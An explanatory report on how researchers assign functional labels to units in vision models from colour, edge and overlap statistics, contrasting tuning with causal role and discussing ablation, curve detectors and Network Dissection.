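# Assigning functional roles to vision model units from simple image statistics

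## What a unit is, and what giving it a role claims

A vision model is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and computes an output, often a score for each of a fixed list of classes such as "sheep" or "panda". It computes this output through layers of intermediate numbers. Training sets the weights that determine these numbers, and nobody decides beforehand what any of them will represent. Researchers who want to know how a trained model works therefore often examine its parts and give them names such as "edge detector" or "dog unit". A large model has tens of thousands of parts, so researchers tend to base the names on quantities that are easy to compute, such as the average colour of the images on which a part responds most.

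A name like "dog unit" may mean that pictures of dogs activate the unit or that the model uses the unit to recognise dogs, and these two claims need different evidence.

### How an image becomes activations

The older of the two main designs, the convolutional neural network (CNN), slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products. This produces another grid, with high numbers where the image locally resembles the pattern in the kernel. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces the idea to Hubel and Wiesel, who found neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to oriented edges within one small patch of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. The numbers in a CNN's grids also have receptive fields,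 which are wider in deep layers than in the first because each layer takes the previous layer's grids as input.

A colour image enters the network as three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. The kernel has a separate window of weights for each input channel, and the network sums the results. In an example from the same textbook's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, the windows over two channels give 19 and 37, so the first entry of the output is 56. A second kernel applied to the same input produces a second output channel. The network then usually applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Later layers typically have smaller grids and many more channels, and the last layer converts their output into class scores.

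A unit is one scalar-valued part of a network. In a CNN, "unit" usually means a channel, which repeats one small computation at every position. The unit's activation on an image is the resulting grid of values, called the activation map, though people often reduce the map to its maximum or average.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" size), and adds a second learned vector that marks the position. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. Twelve blocks follow, each with two steps. In the attention step, every vector receives a weighted mixture of information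 from all the others. In the feed-forward step, the model processes each vector separately, expanding the 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a smooth variant of ReLU, and compressing them to 768 again. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from. After the last block, the model computes the class scores from the class token alone, as the textbook's *Transformers for Vision* explains.

What counts as a unit is less obvious in a vision transformer. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, took the same entry from every patch's vector and arranged the entries by patch position, which gives an activation map much like a CNN's. They tried this at several places in the model and synthesised an image that strongly excites each unit. The images were high-frequency noise for the vectors inside the attention step, but recognisable for the 3,072 numbers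 in the middle of each feed-forward step. Those numbers are what most people now mean by a unit in a vision transformer, and the Base model has 36,864 of them. One, in the fifth block, looked like a gravel unit. The photograph that excited it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the activation map was bright on the pebbles and dark on the lizard. Activation is less localised in the last block, where a unit that responds to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the whole picture, so its map gives little information about where the cart is.

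A single unit may not be the right part to name. The textbook's chapter on channels warns that edge detection may correspond to a direction in channel space, meaning a particular mixture of channels, rather than to a single channel. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis. They discuss sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They point out that these networks can find features that are easier to interpret than neurons, but that the dictionary is not unique.

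### Three kinds of cheap statistic

In this report, a statistic is simple if a researcher can compute it from pixels, image labels or recorded activations without changing the unit. Most simple statistics in use are of three kinds.

Pixel statistics describe the images that excite a unit. The researcher collects the top-activating images, or just the crops where the activation peaks, and measures their average hue, amount of edge, or edge direction.

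Activation statistics compare a unit's responses across images that people have already sorted into classes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers with some of their weights removed, uses two typical statistics. Its discriminability score is based on the AUROC, the chance that a random image of a given class activates the unit more than a random image from outside it. The score ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1 and ignores direction, so a unit that reliably responds less to sheep than to other images scores as high as one that reliably responds more. The paper's label entropy measures how widely the unit's strongest responses are spread across classes, from 0 when they all fall in one class to about 6.91 when they are spread evenly over a thousand.

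Overlap statistics need images in which someone has outlined the objects. The researcher keeps the part of the activation map above some threshold and compares it with the outline, for example by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover.

These numbers vary in quality even as descriptions of what excites a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and checks whether their scores change as they should when labels are missing or extra labels are present. Many common scores fail, including area under the curve, and so do evaluations that look only at highly activating inputs.

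### One set of recordings and three labels

Suppose a researcher runs 50,000 photographs through an image classifier and records the activation of one unit in the later half of the model on each. Nearly all of the hundred photographs with the highest activation show pasture or lawn. Crops taken where the activation peaks are much greener than the average photograph and full of fine edges. The unit's mean activation is highest for the class "sheep".

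Someone who started from hue would label the unit "detects green", and someone who started from edges would label it "detects fine texture". Someone who sorted the classes by mean activation might well label it "supports the class sheep". The recordings fit all three labels, because grass is green and finely textured, and sheep tend to stand on it.

Neuroscientists know well that a response to one feature can pass for a response to another. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of an experimenter who looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples and uses a variety that turns red as it ripens. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. They describe the problem using information theory, where s is the feature of interest, n is a rival feature, r is the response, H is the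 uncertainty about a variable, and I is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The response's sensitivity to s is I(s; r) / H(s), which is 1 if an observer could determine s from the response without error. Its specificity to s is I(s; r) / H(r), which is 1 if s explains all of the response's variation. Neither measure separates ripeness from colour, so the experimenter has to hold colour fixed and compute I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), the sensitivity to ripeness that remains once colour is known.

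For the grass unit, s is greenness and n is fine texture. If every green area in the 50,000 photographs were finely textured and every finely textured area were green, H(s | n) would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not help. Real collections also contain green walls and grey gravel, so the ratio can usually be calculated, but it then depends on a small minority of unusual images, which are seldom among the top hundred.

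"Green" and "fine texture" are proposals about the unit's tuning, meaning which inputs raise or lower its activation. "Supports the class sheep" is a proposal about the unit's causal role, which is how later layers or the output change when its activation changes. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows the neuroscience terms "receptive field" for what drives a unit and "projective field" for what the unit does downstream.

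A unit can even be very active on a class and lower that class's score. One of the contribution measures that Melander and colleagues consider multiplies a unit's activation by the slope of the class score with respect to it. If the grass unit has an activation of 8 on a photograph of sheep and the slope is −0.5, its contribution to the sheep score is −4. The team found both positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50, a standard CNN, even though its activations after ReLU are never negative. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones elsewhere in the image, so neither "supports" nor "opposes" describes many of these channels well. Large positive and negative contributions separated into different channels only with depth.

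### Editing the image and editing the unit

An intervention is a deliberate change made to see what follows. A researcher studying a unit in a vision model can change either the image or the unit's activation. Editing the image and measuring the unit's response tests a claim about tuning. Overwriting the activation while leaving the image alone, then measuring the effect on later layers or the output, tests a claim about causal role. The most common way to overwrite an activation is ablation, which replaces it with zero or with the unit's average activation. Researchers can also force the activation upwards.

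The labels for the grass unit make different predictions:

| Label | Turn the grass brown, keep its texture | Blur the grass, keep its colour | Set the unit to zero on photographs of sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects green | Activation falls | Activation holds | No prediction |
| Detects fine texture | Activation holds | Activation falls | No prediction |
| Supports the class sheep | No prediction | No prediction | Sheep score falls |

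If either browning or blurring the image stops the unit from responding, the unit needs both the color and the texture, and "grass" is the more accurate label. Empty cells in the table matter as much as filled ones, because a unit that detects green may support the sheep class or have no effect on any class.

Editing an image does not establish a unit's causal role, because the edit changes thousands of other units at the same time. If turning the grass brown lowers the sheep score, any of those units might be responsible. For this reason, Pohl and colleagues regard interventions on the response itself, with stimulus and task unchanged, as strong evidence of a causal role. Their example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion and found that the animals' reports shifted towards that direction.

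Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is counterfactuals about a single case (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. They argue that a description that predicts when a feature will be active shows only an association and leaves the feature's causal role unconfirmed. All three kinds of simple statistic also show only associations, so they leave a unit's causal role unconfirmed too.

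Editing many thousands of units one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* scores each unit by |∂z/∂h · (h − h̄)|, where z is the class score, h the unit's activation and h̄ its mean. This is a linear estimate of how much z would change if h were replaced with h̄, and it can be inaccurate where the network responds nonlinearly. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a high score marks a unit as important for the class but doesn't show whether it raises or lowers z.

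Units are necessary for a behaviour if removing them destroys it, and sufficient if activating them produces it. The grass unit would be necessary for recognising sheep if the model could no longer recognise them without it, and sufficient if increasing its activation on a photograph of an empty road made the model answer "sheep". It is probably neither. A unit can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it, because other units can compensate when it is removed. This is one of several limits on what ablation can reveal.

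Groups of units give clearer results. Melander and colleagues looked for channels that act together in ResNet-50 and ranked them by their weight in the patterns most closely tied to each class. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could classify black widows and little else. They call the channels necessary and sufficient, but they tested sufficiency by removing the other channels, which is slightly different from switching the selected channels on in an image without a spider. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, report that removing units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words caused separate, selective failures of recognition,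 so in this case the units' tuning matched their role.

Calling a unit necessary or sufficient also requires stating what it is necessary or sufficient for. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) reports that category-selective units in 35 models were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the human brain. That leaves open how much the models need those units to recognise anything.

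### Why a role is a question of mediation

To say that the grass unit supports "sheep" is to claim that the photograph changes the unit's activation, which in turn changes the model's answer. Statisticians call a variable in this position a mediator. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that neuroscientists nearly always want to know about mediation, and that words like "represent" and "encode" let them talk as if they had established it.

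Suppose a stimulus s affects a recorded response r, which affects a behaviour b, and s has no other route to b. Recordings are then enough to calculate the effect of r on b, which is Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r), where Cov is covariance. If s also affects b by other routes, this formula can be wrong by any amount. For example, let s be the amount of grass in a photograph, and suppose a grass unit's activation is 2s and the sheep score is 3s, computed entirely from other units. The formula gives the grass unit an effect of 1.5 on the sheep score, although its true effect is zero.

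In a brain, the other routes run through neurons that nobody recorded. A researcher can record everything in an artificial network, but a label based on one unit's statistics still ignores the parallel routes, just as a single electrode does. Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation believable: the neurons correlate with stimulus and behaviour, they are necessary, they are sufficient, and the same activity does not appear in parallel streams. Animal experiments rarely supply all four. In a vision model, the first three are routine, but the last is hard to get because networks often carry similar information in many units at once.

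One distinction Hu and colleagues draw is between information that a network represents and information that it uses. If an observer can decode greenness from a layer, that layer represents greenness, but later layers may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

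The other distinction is between causal relevance and causal role. Suppose that zeroing the grass unit makes the model stop answering "sheep". This shows that the unit is causally relevant, but not that its role is "supports the class sheep". The unit might have suppressed the score for "mountain goat", which now wins, or its absence might have disrupted a later computation unrelated to grass. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which abruptly silencing one brain region stops the song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The abrupt silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. They advise researchers to state which operation they think a component performs and to work out which later quantities should and should not change. For the grass unit, that means checking the sheep and goat scores separately. If the sheep score holds steady while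 the goat score rises, the label is wrong even though zeroing the unit changed the model's answer.

### What a valid label has to do

A label should be repeatable. Another researcher who computes the same statistic on a fresh sample of images should get the same label, and where people choose the labels, independent judges should agree more often than chance. A claim about a type of model, rather than one trained copy, should also hold after retraining from a different random start. Hu and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as a warning, because their individual features can change between training runs although the larger subspaces those features occupy stay much the same.

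A measure used to assign a role should agree with other measures of the same thing. For "detects green", the hue of the unit's top images can be compared with its response to recoloured images. Ablation isn't a suitable comparison because it measures the effect of removing the unit, and a unit may detect green even if removing it changes nothing. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the measures share a weakness. For example, hue, edge content and overlap with outlined grass would all pick out the same unit, whichever of the tuning labels was true.

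The hardest requirement is that the label predict the results of interventions that were not used to choose it. With thousands of units and a long list of possible words, some label will fit almost any set of recordings. A researcher who chose "supports the class sheep" because ablating the unit lowered the sheep score cannot cite that ablation as confirmation. A fair test would be to predict how much the sheep score will rise when the unit's activation is increased on photographs of sheep standing on a road, and then run the intervention.

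## Sorting units by colour, edge and orientation statistics

A program can measure colour from pixels, without labels or human judges. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) used this to score how selective each convolutional unit in VGG-M is for colour. VGG-M is a CNN with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

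### A colour index from averaged images

For each unit, the team collected up to 100 image crops with the highest activation, leaving out any that reached less than 70% of the unit's maximum. They then averaged the crops:

NF = (1/N) Σ wⱼ Iⱼ, with wⱼ = aⱼ / a_max

Here Iⱼ is a crop, aⱼ is the unit's activation on it, a_max is the unit's highest activation on any image, and N is the number of crops. This average, called the neuron feature, is a recognisable picture, such as a slanted edge or a dog's face, if the crops look alike, and a blur if they differ.

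The colour index compares two directions in a colour space that has one axis for brightness and two for hue:

C = (1/90) · arccos( b·v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) )

The vector b is the brightness axis, and v is the first principal component of the averaged image's colours, the direction in which they vary most. Pixels where the crops agree get more weight. The arccosine gives the angle between b and v in degrees, and dividing by 90 puts the index between 0 and 1. An averaged image that varies only from dark to light has an index of 0. If its colours vary as much from red to green as from dark to light, the angle is 45 degrees and the index is 0.5.

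About 40% of the 96 units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% of the 256 in the second, and around 20% in the deeper layers, which have 512 units each. Rafegas and colleagues conclude that the number of colour-selective units falls with depth, but it is the share that falls. Forty per cent of 96 is about 38 units, and 20% of 512 is about 102. (Their index of selectivity for object classes rose with depth.)

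The index would be misleading for two kinds of unit. The grass unit's top crops average to green, so its index could be high even if the unit responded only to fine texture. A unit that responded to bright red, green and blue objects but never to grey ones would have a greyish average and so a low index, even though it responds to colour.

The team intervened only on the images. Converting a sample of ImageNet photographs to greyscale raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. So the network as a whole relies on colour, but the test doesn't show that it relies on the units with a high index, because the team ablated none of them. They could have tested this by ablating the high-index units and, separately, an equal number of low-index units from the same layers. If the labels describe a causal role, only the first ablation should make the network less sensitive to the loss of colour.

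### Tuning curves from gratings and hues

Top-activating images also don't show what lowers a unit's activation. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) criticise a closely related method by Rafegas and Vanrell for this reason. That method calls a unit "double opponent" if its top images fall into two groups of roughly opposite hue. In neuroscience, a neuron is opponent if some stimuli raise its response above a baseline and others push it below. A unit with both red and cyan patches among its top images might be comparing the two colours or simply responding to both.

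Harris and colleagues showed each unit greyscale gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bands, at many angles, spacings and offsets. They also showed it plain colours at every whole degree of hue, with saturation and lightness fixed. Plotting the response against angle or hue gives a tuning curve, which is compared with a baseline, the unit's response to a black image. A unit is opponent if its responses fall on both sides of the baseline and non-opponent if they stay on one side. If none of these images changes the response, the unit is classed as unresponsive, though it may respond to patterns more complex than a grating or a plain colour.

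Whether this procedure labels a unit opponent depends on the choice of baseline. Take a unit whose activation is 2R + G, where R and G are the amounts of red and green from 0 to 1. Its activation is 2 for pure red, 1 for pure green, and 0 for pure blue and for black. The unit is non-opponent relative to black, because no hue takes its activation below 0. Mid-grey gives 1.5, so the same unit is opponent relative to mid-grey, because red gives a higher activation and blue a lower one. Black is a reasonable baseline, but the resulting label means "opponent relative to black".

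The team applied the method to small CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The tuning curves for one unit showed no opponency, only a broad response to blue that peaked at a hue of about 240 degrees. A picture of how each input pixel affects the unit had misleadingly suggested that it compared a central spot of one colour with a surround of another. Across many networks, restricting the second layer to very few channels made nearly all of its units opponent to both hue and gratings, while most units in the next layer became non-opponent.

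Harris and colleagues also tested networks before training. The hues that most excited or inhibited the units already clustered at the extremes of the red, green and blue channels. A preference for pure red may therefore come from how the network receives its input, so researchers need the untrained network as a control before attributing the preference to learning.

Artificial stimuli can also show that a label suggested by photographs is wrong. Some units in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse detail on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they respond to this change in frequency even where there is no object boundary. In photographs, they could be mistaken for boundary detectors because they often respond at the edges of objects, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background.

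### Families sorted by hand

The best-known catalogue of early units covers InceptionV1. It groups all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, based on synthesised images, dataset examples, and the weights connecting each unit to the layers before and after it.

Most units in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular angle and width, or colour-contrast detectors. The second layer adds "complex Gabor" units, which respond to an edge whichever side is darker, even if its position shifts slightly. The third layer adds detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves, and line detectors make up about a quarter of its units. The fourth has detectors for larger curves, small circles and the absence of colour, and the fifth has detectors for object boundaries, fur and crude heads. The researchers describe these families of units as ad hoc, and some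 as only a convenience. They analysed some units in detail but spent only a few minutes on many others.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested whether an automatic method would find the same distinctions. A tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus, such as edge angle, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of units. The team recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each of a million photographs, then reduced the recordings to a few directions. To interpret a direction, they synthesised images for points along it and looked at what changed from one end to the other.

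The first test used 28 artificial Gabor filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis (PCA), which requires perpendicular directions, missed angle, and two other methods recovered none of the three.

For InceptionV1, the hand-made families suggested seven dimensions: the three Gabor properties and four colour contrasts, such as orange against blue. With 16 components, ICA recovered all seven in each of the first two layers. PCA missed green–red contrast in both layers and Gabor frequency in the first.

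This is good evidence that the catalogue's main distinctions are present in the activations, but the people who judged the images knew which seven properties they hoped to find. Dey and colleagues acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias and the lack of a quantitative measure of success. The score also counts only the expected properties that were found, so it doesn't show whether the leftover components among the 16 represent something the catalogue missed. The method doesn't show what the later layers do with any of these dimensions either.

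### A constant that changes the label

Edges can also provide a "shape" or "texture" label. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, define a Shape–Texture Index for image patches. They used it to describe the image regions that, when covered up, most affected their model of mouse visual cortex. The same formula could also describe a unit's top crops.

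The calculation starts by finding the edges in a patch and thinning them to lines one pixel wide. Each line has an angle θ, measured between its endpoints, and a tortuosity, which is its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. The index combines the two:

R = | (1/N) Σ exp(iθⱼ) |

Tex = 1 − exp(−α(T − 1))

STI = R − Tex

R is close to 1 if the N lines point the same way and close to 0 if their directions cancel out. T is the average tortuosity, which is 1 for straight lines and higher for wiggly ones. A positive index means shape dominates, and a negative one means texture does.

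The constant α sets how quickly wiggliness counts as texture, and the definition requires only that it be positive. Consider a patch with R = 0.4 and T = 1.2, so its lines are on average 20% longer than the straight route:

| α | Texture term | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − e^(−0.2) = 0.18 | +0.22 | Shape |
| 5 | 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63 | −0.23 | Texture |

The label flips at α = −ln(0.6) / 0.2, or about 2.55, even though the image and the model stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that most of their scores lay near zero, where a modest change in α can move a patch across zero. They treat the index as a continuous scale and describe mixed patches as the most common kind, which is safer than sorting patches into two bins.

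The coherence term also wrongly depends on the direction in which a program traces each edge. A horizontal line gets an angle of 0 degrees when traced from the left and 180 degrees when traced from the right. Two parallel lines traced in opposite directions would therefore cancel and give R = 0, even though they have the same orientation. Doubling the angles before averaging, a standard remedy for orientations, would prevent this.

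Covering a region of the image is an intervention that shows the region matters to the model, but it removes shape and texture together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Telling them apart would require separate edits that straighten the edges or scramble the texture.

### Two texture measures that disagreed

Choosing a different measure can matter more than tuning a constant. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, heavily altered photographs without changing a classifier's correct answer. To find out what the alterations destroyed, Borji compared each altered image with its original using two texture measures.

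A co-occurrence matrix counts how often each pair of grey levels appears a fixed distance apart, and yields statistics such as contrast and homogeneity. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the image. For both, a similarity of 1 means that the texture statistics have not changed.

On CIFAR-10 images, co-occurrence similarity fell from 0.83 for the smallest alteration to 0.30 for the next, and then to zero, while Gram similarity stayed close to 1 throughout. A researcher would therefore conclude that the texture was gone if they used only co-occurrence similarity, but that it was intact if they used only Gram similarity.

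Borji dismisses the Gram result as uninformative because the overall amount of colour dominates it. For example, suppose a Gram matrix has one large entry, 10, and one small entry, 1, and the alteration doubles the small one. The cosine similarity between (10, 1) and (10, 2) is 0.995, so even doubling an entry can have almost no effect on the result. Co-occurrence statistics may instead be too sensitive, since fine noise alters the grey levels of neighbouring pixels even where a person would still see the same fabric or fur. Human ratings of texture similarity would be one way to decide between the two measures. If a unit is labelled "texture" using only one of them, the label should include the name of that measure.

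### Two recent taxonomies

Researchers still sort units by appearance. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained image classifiers to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. They sorted the 64 first-layer filters into smooth single-colour filters, filters divided between two near-complementary colours, and Gabor-like edge detectors. They suggested a function for each type, such as estimating overall illumination or extracting object contours.

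Kihara and colleagues supported this with two statistics from the first layer: how similar a filter's red, green and blue weights are, and how similar its neighbouring weights are. In a network trained only to imitate the event-camera network, colour similarity was 0.747 and neighbour similarity was 0.575, compared with 0.549 and 0.391 in an ordinary network. A third network, which learned from both the event-camera network and the usual labels, scored 0.544 and 0.398, almost the same as the ordinary one. But its accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points on greyscale images, while the ordinary network's fell by more than 11. Comparing only the first-layer statistics would have missed this difference, which they trace mainly to the layers just after the first.

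They tested their account by rotating the hue of a photograph. Many early channels in the ordinary network changed their response, while very few did in the network trained purely by imitation. This supports a claim about how those channels are tuned, but it doesn't test the proposed jobs of the three filter types. Testing those would require removing one type at a time and checking whether the network lost the corresponding ability.

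*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) sorts units by explicit thresholds rather than by appearance. The team studied LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. It processes both as tokens, which are patches of the image or pieces of words. For each unit, the team took the 50 image–text samples that activated it most and rescaled its activations to a 0–10 scale. A sample passes the visual test if more than four image tokens score above 2, and the text test if more than two text tokens score above 3. Samples that pass only one test are labelled "visual" or "text" accordingly, those that pass both are "multimodal", and those that pass neither are "unknown". The unit's probability of belonging to each type is the share of its 50 samples with that label.

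The rule is easy to repeat, but its cut-offs can produce odd results. A sample with activations of 2.1 on five image tokens and 9 on two text tokens is classed as "visual", although its strongest activations are on text.

Of the model's 352,256 units, 5.4% had a probability above 80% of being visual, 14.2% of being text, 5.5% of being multimodal and 5.7% of being unknown. The remaining 69% or so fit no type that clearly. The only group Xu and colleagues ablated was the unknown one. Removing the most clearly unknown 3.2% of all units reduced accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 64.1%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 62.9%. Removing 14.6% reduced it to 58.9% and 54.3% respectively. The unknown units therefore matter less than average, though the model does use them. Because the visual, text and multimodal groups were not ablated, their labels describe only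 the units' tuning. One could test whether the visual units have a visual role by ablating them and checking whether the model gets worse at questions about images but not at questions about text.

### The evidence for curve detectors

Establishing a label about tuning takes much more evidence, as work on one family of units in InceptionV1 shows. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in the fifth layer that seem to respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They separated four claims that "detects curves" might involve: curves themselves, and not something correlated with them, cause the activation; many different curves do so; the units have no meaningful second function; and together the units cover all orientations. Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, each counting against a different rival explanation.

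| What the team did | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images that excite the unit strongly, including with a term that rewards variety | The unit responds about equally to several unrelated things |
| Sampled dataset images at all levels of activation | The top images are unrepresentative |
| Traced activations back to the units in the previous layer that caused them | The unit detects clocks, which are common among its top images |
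| Labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations | People see curves because they know the activation is high |
| Measured how the whole family responds as images rotate | The units are unrelated, or orientation is incidental |
| Drew artificial curves with different radii, orientations and colours | The unit responds to brightness, colour or texture that accompanies curves |
| Drew artificial angles and gradually rounded them | Any shape with the right orientation will do |

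Some simple drawings of curves raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Angles activated it less, and its response grew as the angles became rounder.

The hand labels are less conclusive. Cammarata labelled the images alone, so there is no measure of agreement between judges. For the one unit studied this way, the team weighted each activation level by its frequency to estimate how much of the unit's total output comes from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images, and found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. This explanation may well be right, but it would have been more convincing if a second person had labelled the same images. In the tests with artificial stimuli, barely visible changes to a drawing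 could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units detect curves reliably in ordinary photographs but not under every small change.

Two other studies strengthen the case. *Curve Circuits* (2021), from the same project, worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then used that method to build artificial curve units by hand. These responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, which would be unlikely if the account of what the units compute were badly wrong. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested single CNN units the way an electrophysiologist tests neurons and found that many respond to a particular curvature of an object's boundary wherever it appears.

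By causality, Cammarata and colleagues mean that curves in the image cause the unit to activate. The evidence in the table makes "detects curves" one of the best-supported tuning labels for any unit in a vision model. None of that evidence comes from overwriting the unit's activation to see what changes in the output, so the unit's contribution to recognising a clock or a wheel has to be measured separately.

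### Ablating orientation-selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that Ukita (2018) found that CNNs whose units are more selective for orientation tend to generalise better to new images. Ablating highly orientation-selective units also reduced classification accuracy more than ablating weakly selective ones, so a simple tuning statistic predicted something about the units' effect on the output.

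However, the prediction concerns only the units' importance, which is one part of their role. A fall in overall accuracy doesn't show that later layers were using the units for their information about orientation. Highly selective units might also have larger activations or stronger connections, so they would need to be compared with less selective units that match them on such properties. A more specific test would ablate only the units tuned to vertical edges and check whether the network loses more sensitivity to vertical edges than to horizontal ones.

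Ablation is limited because other units can compensate for a missing one. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that it applies to a network that has already learned to depend on its units, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop orientation selectivity in the first place.

### Why simple statistics work best in early layers

A first-layer unit in VGG-M takes 7 by 7 pixels in three colours as input, or 147 values. Before the nonlinearity, its activation is a weighted sum of those values plus a constant. Among patches with the same total energy, the one with the highest sum is a scaled copy of the weights. The crops that activate the unit most, and their average, therefore resemble the weights, and the hue or edge angle of that average almost fully describes what the unit computes.

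By the fifth layer, a unit's receptive field covers 139 by 139 pixels, or nearly 58,000 input values, and its activation has passed through several nonlinearities, so very different crops can excite it equally. The average of those crops may be a blur that resembles none of them, and the unit's colour index then describes the blur. For the same reason, Harris and colleagues warn that their labels, such as "opponent", may not mean the same thing in deeper layers as in early ones.

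The list of possible labels grows in later layers. A researcher can test every hue and a fine grid of angles and spacings with a few thousand images, but Cammarata and colleagues note that nobody can draw every possible shape. Dey and colleagues had seven definite expectations for the first two layers and expected the properties of later layers to be much less clear. Confounds also become more common because units in later layers respond to larger patches of the image. Greenness and fine texture have less chance to appear together in a patch 7 pixels wide, which is too small to contain a meadow, than in one that can hold grass, a fence and part of a sheep.

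All of these advantages concern tuning, meaning what excites a unit. "Responds to vertical edges" may describe an early unit's tuning almost completely, but no short phrase describes how the unit affects the model's answer, because it is many layers away from the output and many later units can use its activation in different ways. Melander and colleagues found mixed positive and negative contributions in the early channels of ResNet-50, which is consistent with this explanation.

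## Network Dissection: naming units by overlap with labelled objects

Units in later layers often respond to things like heads, lamps or snow, which no colour or edge statistic can identify. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names such units automatically by measuring how much the regions where they activate overlap with outlined objects.

### From activation map to label

Network Dissection combined five existing datasets into one collection, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

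The procedure for a unit k has six steps:

1. Run every image x through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images together.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the gaps by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These form the unit's active region, M_k(x).
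5. For every concept c, compare the active region with the labelled region, L_c(x).
6. Keep the concept with the highest score, and drop the label unless that score exceeds 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums cover all images with labels of the relevant type, and the division happens after summing, so one large airplane counts for more than several small ones. The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

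Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, changed several of these choices:

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active region | Top 0.5% of activations | Top 1% |
| Images | Broden | Scene photographs, or images made by a generator |
| Source of the outlines | Existing labelled datasets | Predictions of a segmentation model |
| Concepts | 1,197, including textures and scenes | 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours |
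| Cut-off | 4% | 4% |

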